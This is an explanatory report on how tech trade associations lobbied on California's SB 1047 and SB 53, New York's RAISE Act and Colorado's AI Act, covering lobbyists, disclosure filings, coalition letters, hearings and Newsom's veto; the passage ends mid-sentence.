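# Tech trade association lobbying on state AI bills: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Colorado's AI Act

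## The associations, their state lobbyists and what lobbying records disclose

Between 2024 and 2026, five trade associations lobbied against, or for changes to, four state measures on artificial intelligence (AI). A trade association is a body that member companies fund to speak for them to lawmakers. The five are TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), NetChoice and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber). The four measures are:

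- California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of powerful AI models, and the companies supplying the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against critical harms, in the summary of the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024); Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- California's SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill of the following year, became law in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).
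- New York's RAISE Act puts guardrails on large AI developers to guard against "catastrophic risks", as Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) describes it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it.
- Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, set duties for companies whose AI systems help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care; the legislature later delayed the law and then replaced it.

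The California and New York measures regulate companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to MultiState (2025), this focus sets SB 53 apart from most state AI bills, which regulate deployers, the businesses that use AI on customers, applicants or workers. Colorado's law covers both developers and deployers, which gave more companies a reason to hire a lobbyist in Denver. Hospitals and insurers have more at stake in that law than in a bill about frontier models.

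### Who funds the associations

TechNet is a network of technology executives. In October 2024 it had over 90 member companies with 4.5 million employees, according to its presentation to a Colorado legislative task force (TechNet, 2024). TechNet's *Member Announcements* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Scale AI and Cohere as new members. Its website lists Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, and David Zapolsky, who holds a similar post at Amazon, as members of its executive council. In June 2026 TechNet named Mamoon Hamid, a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, chair of the council.

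Membership does not commit a company to every position the association takes. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 in the same season that TechNet opposed it unless amended, meaning TechNet would drop its opposition if the bill's author made certain changes.

CCIA is older and more international. CCIA's *State Legislation* says its members employ more than 1.6 million people and that it has worked on "open markets, open systems, and open networks" for more than 50 years. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta are members. Chamber of Progress, founded by former Google policy executive Adam Kovacevich, is the youngest of the five and the only one that describes itself politically, as center-left. It calls its funders "partners" and says they have no vote on its positions; Google, Amazon and Apple have been among them. Its lobbying in California extends well beyond AI. One of its 2024 filings lists support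 for expanding service by Waymo, the self-driving car company that belongs to Google's parent.

NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, lobbies like the other associations but is best known for suing states. It has challenged social media and child-safety laws in several states, including California. Legislators therefore have some reason to expect a lawsuit if they pass a bill that NetChoice has called unconstitutional.

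CalChamber represents business in general, from farms to car dealers. CalChamber's *2025 Major Victories* (2026) lists successes against bills on store discounts and loyalty programs, car dealers' legal liability and water permits. The association also goes to court, and the same document claims an early win against a 2024 state law limiting what employers may say to workers about unions. CalChamber is useful to technology companies partly because it represents so many kinds of business. A legislator who would discount a letter from Google's own lobbyist may take one from the state's employers more seriously. Google has sought the same effect through small businesses. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) found that the company recruited them to oppose a California privacy bill while largely hiding its own role in the campaign.

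Google is thus a member or partner of four of the five associations, all but CalChamber. When several of these associations sign a coalition letter (one letter to a committee or governor from several organizations), they represent some of the same companies, so counting signatures overstates the number of separate interests behind the letter.

### The lobbyists

Each association puts an employee in charge of its lobbying in one state or region. "State director" serves as a general term for the job, though actual titles vary. The people who handled the four measures, with the posts they held at the time, were:

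| Association | Lobbyist | Post |
|---|---|---|
| CalChamber | Ronak Daylami | Policy advocate |
| TechNet | Dylan Hoffman, then Robert Boykin | Executive director for California and the Southwest |
| TechNet | Ruthie Barko | Executive director for Colorado and the central states |
| TechNet | Christopher Gilrein | Executive director for the Northeast, including New York |
| Chamber of Progress | Robert Singleton | Senior director of policy and public affairs for California and the West |
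| Chamber of Progress | Todd O'Boyle | Senior director of technology policy |
| Chamber of Progress | Brianna January | Director of state and local government relations for the Northeast |
| CCIA | Khara Boender, then Megan Stokes | State policy director |
| CCIA | Aodhan Downey | State policy manager for the West |
| CCIA | Kyle Sepe | State policy manager for the Northeast |
| NetChoice | Carl Szabo | Vice president and general counsel |

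In June 2024, Boender sent a California assemblymember a joint letter, also signed by Daylami and Szabo, opposing AB 2655, a bill on election deepfakes (Boender 2024). Their work covers many issues. In February 2025, Stokes wrote to Vermont's legislature about a children's design code (Stokes 2025, *Testimony from Computer and Communications Industry Association*), and nearly every state had an AI bill that year. TechNet lists offices in Sacramento and Denver but none in New York State.

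Outside lobbyists often speak for the trade associations in Sacramento. Digital Democracy, a database run by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, records who testified for whom. Its *NetChoice* entry lists Cameron Demetre, Shane Lavigne and Margaret Gladstein as the California witnesses for 2023 and 2024, and none of their eight listed appearances concerned SB 1047. By 2026 Naomi Padron was speaking for CCIA at most of the hearings in the *Computer And Communications Industry Association* entry, while Alicia Priego, Brenda Contreras, Sophia Quach and Stephanie Jimenez split the appearances in the *Chamber Of Progress* entry. The CCIA entry also lists one appearance by Robert Boykin, who may have changed jobs or spoken for two groups at once, which is common. In either case, a witness's name is weak evidence of who is paying.

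### Where a lobbyist can act on a bill

An association's first opportunity to influence a bill is a letter to the committee. Before a hearing, committee staff write an analysis of the bill that lists the organizations for and against it, so a letter that arrives in time shows the association's name to every member who votes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named CalChamber, TechNet and Chamber of Progress as opponents of SB 1047 on the first page of its analysis. Pluribus News reported that the bill's opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a Senate tally. In such a tally, a one-person nonprofit counts as much as a federation of thousands of companies, and the positions apply only to the version of the bill that the letter writers had read. An early Senate analysis of SB 53, written when the bill covered only whistleblowers and a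 public computing cluster, lists no opposition.

Testimony comes next. California committees usually hear two main witnesses from each side for about two minutes apiece, after which everyone else in line may give only a name, an organization and a position. One person may testify on several bills in a day. Dylan Hoffman testified on at least eight bills before two committees on July 2, 2024, according to CalMatters' *Tech Net* entry. Two weeks earlier, CCIA (2024) had announced testimony on three bills in a single day.

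Most of the bargaining happens between hearings, when lobbyists discuss amendments with the bill's author and committee staff. A letter often opens these talks. The June 2024 letter on election deepfakes, for example, opposed the bill but offered to work with its author on "a workable solution". An "oppose unless amended" position gives a lobbyist leverage, since the author can remove a name from the list of opponents by changing a clause.

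When a bill reaches the full chamber, associations send a floor alert, a page or so urging every member to vote no. If the bill passes, they send the governor a veto request. On SB 53, Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), a law firm's account, mentions a coalition letter to Wiener with TechNet among the signers, a letter of opposition from Chamber of Progress to the Assembly's privacy committee, and a veto request from the Consumer Technology Association.

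Trade associations keep lobbying after a bill is signed, because agencies often have to write detailed rules to implement it. In June 2026 CCIA (2026) testified before California's Department of Justice on regulations under SB 976, a 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. It asked for clear, objective definitions that would not cover services the legislature had not meant to regulate. CCIA had opposed SB 976 as a bill, and NetChoice sued the state over it.

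In a presentation in Colorado, TechNet said that in 2024 it worked on 761 bills in 45 states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia, and tracked another 2,240. It said 465 of these roughly 3,000 bills dealt with AI, a 588% increase on 2023, which implies fewer than 70 the year before. "Worked on" could mean anything from sending a single letter to negotiating for a year.

### What the three states require lobbyists to report

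California's lobbying rules come from its Political Reform Act. The California Secretary of State's *Lobbying Directory 2023-2024* (2023) explains the terms. A lobbyist is, broadly, someone whom a client or employer pays to communicate directly with officials to influence legislation or regulations. A lobbying firm does this under contract for clients. A lobbyist employer is an organization that employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm, and all five associations are lobbyist employers when they lobby in Sacramento. Lobbyists, firms and employers all file quarterly financial reports, which the state posts on its Cal-Access website. Employers must report the sources and amounts of payments for lobbying and identify the bills and agencies they lobbied.

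Employers do not have to report how much they spent on any one bill (CalMatters, 2024), and most filers do not give their position. The California Land Title Association does volunteer its positions, and its filings show a change that bill numbers alone would not. In the second quarter of 2024 it reported opposing both SB 1047 and AB 1008, a privacy bill. The next quarter it still opposed SB 1047 but was neutral on AB 1008. Both filings appear in *AB 1008*, a page of lobbying disclosures from California Target Book, a political reference service. The tech associations' reports on the same page list only bill numbers. Target Book also warns that Cal-Access filings do not identify the legislative session, so a filing that mentions "SB 53" could refer to an unrelated bill from an earlier session.

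In New York, lobbyists file reports with the Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government every two months, and their clients file twice a year. The reports list fees and expenses, the bills at issue, and the officials or bodies the lobbyists approached. They share the main gap in California's reports, because they give a client's fee as one total for all the bills listed.

Professional lobbyists in Colorado must report their income to the Secretary of State monthly and, during a session, disclose new work within days. For each bill they lobby on, they must also state whether the client supports it, opposes it, wants to amend it or is only monitoring it. This makes Colorado's filings the best of the three states' for learning which side a client was on, although they too leave unclear how much a client spent lobbying on a single bill.

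The legislature's own records are the better source for associations' positions in California. Digital Democracy compiles these positions from testimony and committee letters, and lists TechNet as "Against" SB 1047. Matching records to an organization still takes judgment, and the database's staff had to link TechNet's activity across eleven versions of its name.

### What the associations filed on the four measures

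Two of the five associations listed SB 1047 in filings that California Target Book collects on its page *SB 1327*. That page covers a different bill, which proposed charging large technology platforms to pay for local news.

| Quarter of 2024 | Association | Bills on its report, including SB 1047 | Payment to an outside firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | CCIA | 33 | None on the page |
| April to June | Chamber of Progress | 25 | $15,000 to Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck |
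| July to September | CCIA | 25 | None on the page |
| July to September | Chamber of Progress | 30 | $45,000 to Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck |

Brownstein's $60,000 in fees over the two quarters covered ten bills, including SB 1047. The firm listed the same ten bills in both quarters, but its fee tripled in the summer quarter. That quarter included the last votes on SB 1047 and Newsom's veto, but the news-funding bills and a social media bill on the list were also nearing decisions, so the increase may not have been due to SB 1047 alone. The page shows only filings that also mention the news bill, so the absence of TechNet, NetChoice and CalChamber is not evidence of whether they lobbied on SB 1047.

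Member companies also lobbied for themselves, so an association's report shows only part of what its members spend on a bill. From July to September 2024, Amazon paid three Sacramento firms $60,000 each for work on lists of bills that included SB 1047, and Meta paid Axiom Advisors $48,000 for work on seven bills, including SB 1047.

This report has no comparable filing by any of the five associations for SB 53, the RAISE Act or Colorado's AI Act. Press analyses of those fights focus on companies. In New York, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta concentrated their lobbying money on bills like the RAISE Act, Bloomberg Government reported in December 2025, while the bill awaited Hochul's decision. In California, AI and cryptocurrency companies put more than $39 million into state politics in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*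 (2026). CalMatters' *Big Tech spends big in California* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent nearly $30 million that year. Of that, $20 million went to a political committee that backs candidates who favor AI deregulation, and at least $4.6 million went to lobbying. The legislature considered more than 50 AI bills in the session that began in December 2024, so SB 53's share of the lobbying money is unknown.

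### Two totals that mislead

KQED (2024) reported that CalChamber spent a little less than $1.2 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2024. That paid for work on more than 100 bills and for lobbying four agencies, including the state's workplace safety regulator and its water board. CalChamber's witnesses took positions that quarter on diet pills, a tax on large fortunes and mediation over family leave. The Senate Judiciary Committee heard SB 1047 on April 2, two days after the quarter ended. The $1.2 million therefore shows almost nothing about CalChamber's lobbying on SB 1047, though it is a fair measure of the group's presence in Sacramento, where it has been the sixth-largest lobbyist employer since 2005.

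Google's figures are even more misleading. The company reported more than $10.7 million for the third quarter of 2024, the largest quarterly total by anyone in a decade, while it was fighting SB 1047. It had averaged about $261,000 a quarter over the previous two quarters, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024). A reader who knew only the total, the dates and the veto could easily conclude that Google had spent a fortune to kill the bill.

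Most of Google's reported spending went to two groups, with $7 million for CCIA and $2.75 million for the California Taxpayers Association. Those groups spent $9.7 million on media consulting and ran television and social media advertisements against two bills that would have made large platforms pay for journalism. The remaining sum, roughly $1 million, covered lobbying on more than 30 bills and of the governor's office and several agencies. CalMatters reported that some of Google's money went to fighting AI regulation, but the filing gives no amount. Wiener, whose bill Google opposed, told LAist that the company's lobbying on it inside the Capitol "was not a tidal wave of activity" and that its opposition was "much more online and on social media". Such online campaigning can matter a good deal yet barely appear in a report on lobbyists' pay.

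The same money distorts CCIA's record. CCIA listed SB 1047 on its report for that quarter and spent hundreds of times more than in the spring, but nearly all of the increase went to advertising firms in Washington. Adding Google's report to CCIA's also counts the $7 million twice.

Statewide totals are even harder to tie to any single bill. Organizations of all kinds spent a record amount lobbying California's government in 2024. LAist (2025) put the total at roughly $540 million, and Bloomberg Government's *Energy, Tech Led Lobbying Spending of $545 Million in California* (2025) put it at $545 million, with energy spending more than technology.

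The best-known figure on lobbying over Colorado's AI Act comes from an Axios Denver analysis of state records, quoted in Simon (2025), *Colorado's AI Act*. The analysis found that more than 100 companies and organizations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape the main bill on the act in the August 2025 special session, which lasted about a week. Simon, a strong defender of the law, rounds this up to "over 150" and treats them all as lobbyists for the technology industry. But the count covers everyone with a registered interest in the bill, including Amazon, a coalition of technology chief executives, and major health care companies, which the law would have bound as deployers. It does not separate opponents from supporters or give a figure for TechNet, Chamber of Progress, CCIA or NetChoice. It is good evidence of how many organizations thought the bill was worth hiring a lobbyist for.

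## Opposing SB 1047 in California: testimony, coalition letters and the veto

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered only AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Staff at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power.

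Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and build in the ability to shut it down fully. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of any of these.

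Only the attorney general could sue over these safety duties. A violation that injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety could cost a developer up to 10% of the price of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations.

The associations first opposed a version of SB 1047 that was quite different from the later one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis (2024) describes the March 20 version, and the Assembly committee printed the June amendments in full. In the table, "fine-tuning" means training an existing model further on new data.

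| Provision | March 20 version | After the June 18 amendments | As passed in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same |
| Safety standard | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities before training, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" against unreasonable risk |
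| Signed statement to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
| When a fine-tuner becomes the responsible developer | Not in the committee's summary | At 3 × 10^25 operations | At 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Required from 2028 | Required every year from 2026 |
| State overseer | New Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no division |

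The audit dates show that some of these changes made the bill stricter. Wiener added the $100 million threshold after the April 30 version, and explained in a July letter that he wanted to avoid accidentally covering startups (Wiener, 2024).

### The letters to the Senate

Chamber of Progress wrote first, on March 11, when Todd O'Boyle told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill regulated developers when it should address the people who misuse AI. Chamber of Progress (2024) dismissed the feared harms as "speculative fiction". O'Boyle thought it effectively impossible to make the bill's "positive safety determination", a finding before training that a model would have no hazardous capability, even after outside experts had modified it. He also objected that the bill treated models derived from existing ones more lightly than newly trained ones, which would protect incumbents. But he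 praised CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

On March 26 Ronak Daylami of CalChamber sent the same committee a longer letter for eight organizations. CCIA (2024) and TechNet signed it, along with groups for advertisers, manufacturers, market researchers, software companies and opponents of civil litigation. They described a "catch-22" in which a developer had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until it had determined the model was safe. They asked how to tell which models had performance "similar" to one trained with 10^26 operations. They also objected to liability for downstream uses, the shutdown requirement, identity checks on customers of computing clusters, the new state regulator and the perjury clause. They wanted federal agencies to finish their own standards first.

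By May 8, when Daylami wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the positive safety determination had become a "limited duty exemption" that developers could choose to claim. The signers, now ten with the addition of the California Land Title Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, called this "a distinction without a difference". The Software and Information Industry Association signed both letters (SIIA, 2024), and much of the second repeats the first word for word. The signers acknowledged that the attorney general could now choose whether to sue, but objected that courts could now award punitive damages. They also warned that driving AI investment away would reduce the state's tax revenue. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 later that month (Fortune, 2024).

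### The June 18 hearing

Daylami was one of the two main witnesses against the bill before the Assembly privacy committee. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), she began with a concession. She was still reading the new amendments, but they were the most substantial so far and had turned the bill into a clearer list of requirements. Her remaining objections were:

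- The thresholds for covered models were arbitrary, and the Frontier Model Division would now have the power to change them.
- Developers would answer for downstream misuse and face severe penalties, though they were only one point in the "AI value chain".
- The duties before training were impossible to meet. Developers might have to shut down even harmless products built on a model.
- The duties after training were unworkable. She did not elaborate.
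- Liability would discourage both open and closed models, which made the bill a roundabout regulation of the technology itself.

Committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan thought the European Union's AI Act went further than SB 1047, and asked why companies that would have to comply with it could not do risk assessments for California. Daylami said CalChamber had not had time to compare the two, but others had told her that SB 1047 went further in some respects. She also feared that developers would choose a neighboring state. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it built its models.

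The other opposition witness came from a small weather-forecasting company in San Diego and conceded that its model "would not be covered by this bill in all honesty". The company builds on large models, and its main worry was that regulation might make them scarcer or more expensive. It also feared that it might one day spend $100 million on training, and that it could be held liable if someone used a forecast of dry weather to start a forest fire. The fire example is a poor match for the harms the bill addressed, because it involves no unconventional weapon, cyberattack or autonomous model, and the amendments excluded harms from information that was already publicly accessible.

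Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and took no position on the bill, told the committee that safety testing took a matter of weeks. He put its cost at between hundreds of thousands and several million dollars, a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run.

TechNet's Dylan Hoffman, CCIA's Khara Boender and Chamber of Progress's Robert Singleton only registered their opposition. BSA, another software association, and California Life Sciences opposed the bill unless amended. NetChoice does not appear in the transcript or the committee's list of opponents. Five members had voted to send the bill to the Judiciary Committee when the chair left the roll open for absentees.

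### The floor alert and the veto requests

The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, sent with allied organizations on August 23, acknowledged amendments on the perjury penalty and the timing of training. The groups no longer raised the catch-22 or the Frontier Model Division, but they still objected to the provisions on liability, shutdown, identity checks and the size threshold. They added a comparison with an engine designer who must answer for any dangerous car someone later builds around the engine.

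They also claimed that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns. Phishing would have counted only if it caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage and either struck critical infrastructure or was carried out by a model with little human oversight.

Later in August, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, together with the Bay Area Council, Context Fund, Engine, the R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. They said the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith, but called the harms "entirely theoretical". Wiener answered this charge in an interview with KQED, saying that people were already trying to do such things and AI could make them easier.

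The $100 million threshold depended on the "average market price" of cloud computing, which the eight groups also argued nobody could determine because large customers negotiate their own terms. They did not mention that the bill accepted the developer's own reasonable assessment of the cost. They regretted that CalCompute, which Chamber of Progress had praised in March, had shrunk to a feasibility study.

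Daylami's own veto request followed on September 6, on behalf of the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other organizations, including TechNet, CCIA, the National Venture Capital Association and chambers of commerce in Los Angeles and San Diego. SIIA and the manufacturers' association had signed both spring letters but did not join this request. It repeated most of the floor alert, and the groups offered to support an executive order or a different bill the next year. They also objected that the bill made cluster operators predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, but the June amendments had changed that word to "train".

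### Guarantees of safety

CalChamber told Newsom that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees". The March version came closest to doing so, since a developer had to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability to qualify for an exemption. A developer that could not do this could still train its model under safeguards if no unreasonable risk remained, so the letters overstated the catch-22 when they described it as a complete ban on training. The Assembly committee's staff still quoted CalChamber's argument when they recommended abolishing the exemption. Abolishing it gave CalChamber less than it wanted, because every developer of a covered model then had to write a protocol and assess risks.

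The final bill held developers to "reasonable care", the test used in negligence law, which is much weaker than a guarantee. Wiener said at the June hearing that developers had to mitigate risks, "not to eliminate them". Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three sponsors, added that Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised similar steps at a summit in Seoul a month earlier.

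CalChamber had a stronger argument when it complained that the bill was vague. Developers had little guidance on how much testing was reasonable for dangers nobody had yet observed, and the factors listed in the bill for judging their care were "relevant but not conclusive".

### Liability for others' misuse

Contrary to the engine comparison, SB 1047 would not have made developers "automatically liable". The attorney general would have had to show that a developer had violated one of its duties, and the bill excluded harms that the developer's model had not caused or materially enabled. A company that fine-tuned a model above the threshold would have become its developer and taken over the duties, a point that supporters stressed in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to House Democrats.

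Below that threshold, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm, and it could not pass the liability on to customers by contract. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supported the opponents on this point, doubting that a developer could ensure a model's safety after so much fine-tuning by others. They cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. But OpenAI said fine-tuning began to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens. A third party might therefore make a safe model dangerous long before becoming responsible for it, as in CalChamber's example of one fine-tuning a model on weapons data.

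Wiener replied that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, whereas SB 1047 gave a new claim only to the attorney general. When Assemblymember Joe Patterson asked whether the bill would stop other lawsuits, Wiener said it would not, so the narrow new liability would add to what developers already faced. Wiener also told the committee that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. The final text, however, allowed an injunction for a violation that had not caused a catastrophe, and a fine when there was only an imminent threat to public safety.

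### The shutdown requirement

In the spring, CalChamber's coalition argued that developers would have to build a shutdown capability into their models and so could not release them openly. The June amendments let developers put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model, and exempted modified copies outside their control. The final bill applied the requirement only to models the developer controlled. Wiener (2024) made the same point on August 11 to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who had objected to "kill switches". In September, CalChamber was still attacking "kill switches" without mentioning this limit.

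Daylami was right on a narrower point in June, that a full shutdown meant stopping everything under the developer's control, including harmless uses. But the bill required only that developers be able to do this. They were to set their own written conditions for a shutdown, and the final version required them to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure. For models on a company's own servers, that does not seem unworkable.

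### Open-source models and startups

The bigger risk for open-source developers was the duty of care over modified copies. These developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, for anyone to download and alter. They cannot recall the weights, and users can remove the safeguards. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if altered copies posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so it would have restricted powerful open models more than equally powerful closed ones. The bill did not ban open release, and it did not apply to smaller models.

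Opponents feared that companies like Meta would close their models and leave startups with nothing to build on, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Wiener responded by limiting the shutdown requirement and developers' responsibility for heavily fine-tuned models. The bill also reserved a board seat for the open-source community. Opponents had complained in their spring letters that developers would have to monitor every downstream use to report safety incidents. The final bill largely addressed this by exempting incidents that affected only modified copies the developer did not control.

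Wiener was right that almost no startups would have had new duties, since few could spend $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning. The opponents' indirect argument, that developers would withhold models, is harder to judge. None of their letters named a model that a developer would withhold, and the veto meant that the prediction was never tested.

### Newsom's reasons and the letters

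Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Two of the main reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) closely match CalChamber's. He objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialized ones might be as dangerous. CalChamber's coalition had argued since March that equating size with risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow. Wiener had defended the threshold as a clear way to exempt models that tests had already shown to lack dangerous abilities.

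Newsom also wrote that the bill did not account for whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The spring letters had similarly objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications.

Newsom only partly agreed with the associations about the evidence needed for regulation. He wanted rules based on science and pointed to the federal guidance that CalChamber had urged California to wait for. But he rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He also thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, which contradicted the associations' call for a national solution.

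Newsom did not mention developer liability, open-source models, shutdown or identity checks, which took up much of the letters. These issues may still have influenced him, since a governor chooses which reasons to publish in a veto message. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor, called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

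### Other opponents

Others made these arguments too. Two prominent startup investors, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (2024), campaigned against SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener in August that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken the country's lead in technology. OpenAI also wrote to Wiener that month to oppose it.

Opposition from members of Congress may have mattered more to a Democratic governor. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren warned Wiener that liability for others' misuse would lead developers to stop releasing open-source models. Eight members of California's congressional delegation wrote to Newsom, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Any argument Newsom shared with the associations could therefore have come from several sources. The Chamber of Progress coalition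 also quoted the eight members in its veto letter, and CalChamber quoted Pelosi in its floor alert and its veto request.

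## Narrowing SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a panel of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, how the state should regulate the most powerful models. The group published its final report in June 2025. In July Wiener added several of its recommendations to SB 53, which until then had covered only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

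SB 53 drops SB 1047's duty of care and limits on release. It instead requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, follow what they have published, and report serious incidents. It sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so a developer could comply by writing a weak plan and following it. Latham & Watkins's *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) confirms that the signed law does not make developers liable for what others do with their models.

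### The July 16 hearing

Ronak Daylami of CalChamber and Robert Boykin of TechNet were the main witnesses against the bill when the Assembly privacy committee heard it on July 16. Both held an "oppose unless amended" position, and Daylami thanked Wiener's staff for their outreach. According to CalMatters' transcript, her main objections were:

- The bill used a developer's size as a proxy for the risk of its models.
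- Its definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents and dangerous capabilities were too broad and complicated.
- Detailed disclosures would expose developers' internal protocols to bad actors.
- Third-party audits would create a "cottage industry" without improving safety.
- Enforcement should cover only material violations, and companies should have a right to cure, meaning time to fix a violation before the state could penalize them.

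Boykin added that once a company crossed the compute threshold, the bill covered all its models, including small, low-risk ones. He also thought incident reporting might work better at the national level. Aodhan Downey said CCIA agreed with both witnesses. Robert Singleton of Chamber of Progress said, "We love CalCompute but remain opposed to the rest of the bill."

Wiener told the committee that SB 53 was "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill" and created no new liability for harms. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, supported SB 53 that day but urged him to spend the next two months settling differences with the opposition. She also reminded him that he needed the governor's signature. The line of opponents was shorter than the year before, but the veto of SB 1047 had given the associations more leverage than their numbers in the room would suggest.

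### What changed by September

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote two analyses of the bill, both titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The first covers the July 8 text and the amendments Wiener accepted at the hearing. The second covers the September 5 text, whose terms Newsom signed into law on September 29.

| Objection | After the July hearing | September text and signed law | Did the change meet it? |
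|---|---|---|---|
| Developer size as a proxy for risk | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Main duties apply over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | No |
| Coverage of large developers' smaller models | All their foundation models | Only models over 10^26 operations | Yes |
| Broad definitions | Separate terms for catastrophic risk and dangerous capability | One term, with exemptions | Mostly |
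| Disclosures that help attackers | Detailed protocols, and published assessments of risks from internal use | Simpler frameworks, and confidential summaries on internal use | Partly |
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Yes |
| No right to cure | None, with fines of up to $10 million | None, with fines of up to $1 million | No |

Some changes to SB 53 closely follow the coalition letter that CalChamber sent in July. The signers wanted the definition of catastrophic risk to exclude publicly available information and harms to which a model had not materially contributed, and the September text exempts both. They also objected that the definition covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident, and Wiener limited it to a single incident. He let developers use their existing model cards as transparency reports, as the letter had suggested, and dropped contractors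 from the whistleblower protections. An earlier version let the attorney general change the law's scope, a power the coalition called "unfettered", but the Department of Technology now recommends changes instead.

The committee's September analysis is better evidence than timing alone that the associations caused these changes, because staff wrote that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". But the opposition included other trade groups, and Wiener had told the July hearing that he was also consulting large companies, investors and the governor's administration. The higher revenue threshold ran against the associations' main argument by making the law depend more on developer size. Another change made the law stricter by defining catastrophic risk as harm to more than 50 people, down from 100.

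### The argument about developer size

The working group's own report supported the associations on this point. It cautioned against thresholds based on the developer, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models, and because such thresholds might cover big companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. It concluded that a compute threshold worked best as a first filter for deciding which developers to look at more closely.

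The committee had added a revenue threshold to spare startups, and the associations disagreed about what should replace it. In September, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet asked for a "risk-based framework for all frontier models", which would extend duties to smaller developers. Chamber of Progress had complained in July that the bill's protocols would burden startups. It had also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that does not appear in the committee's summary of the July 8 text.

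A test based on capabilities would target risk more precisely, but someone would have to evaluate a model before its developer knew whether the law applied. The final law keeps the simple numerical thresholds and requires the Department of Technology to reconsider them every year. The department may recommend criteria based on capabilities.

### Disclosure, audits and penalties

The July text of SB 53 let developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalChamber's coalition still compared its disclosure rules to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online. *Senate Bill 53* (2025), an August letter from the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, warned of a "roadmap for bad actors". Given the redaction provision, the coalition's remaining complaint was that developers had to describe and justify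 each redaction.

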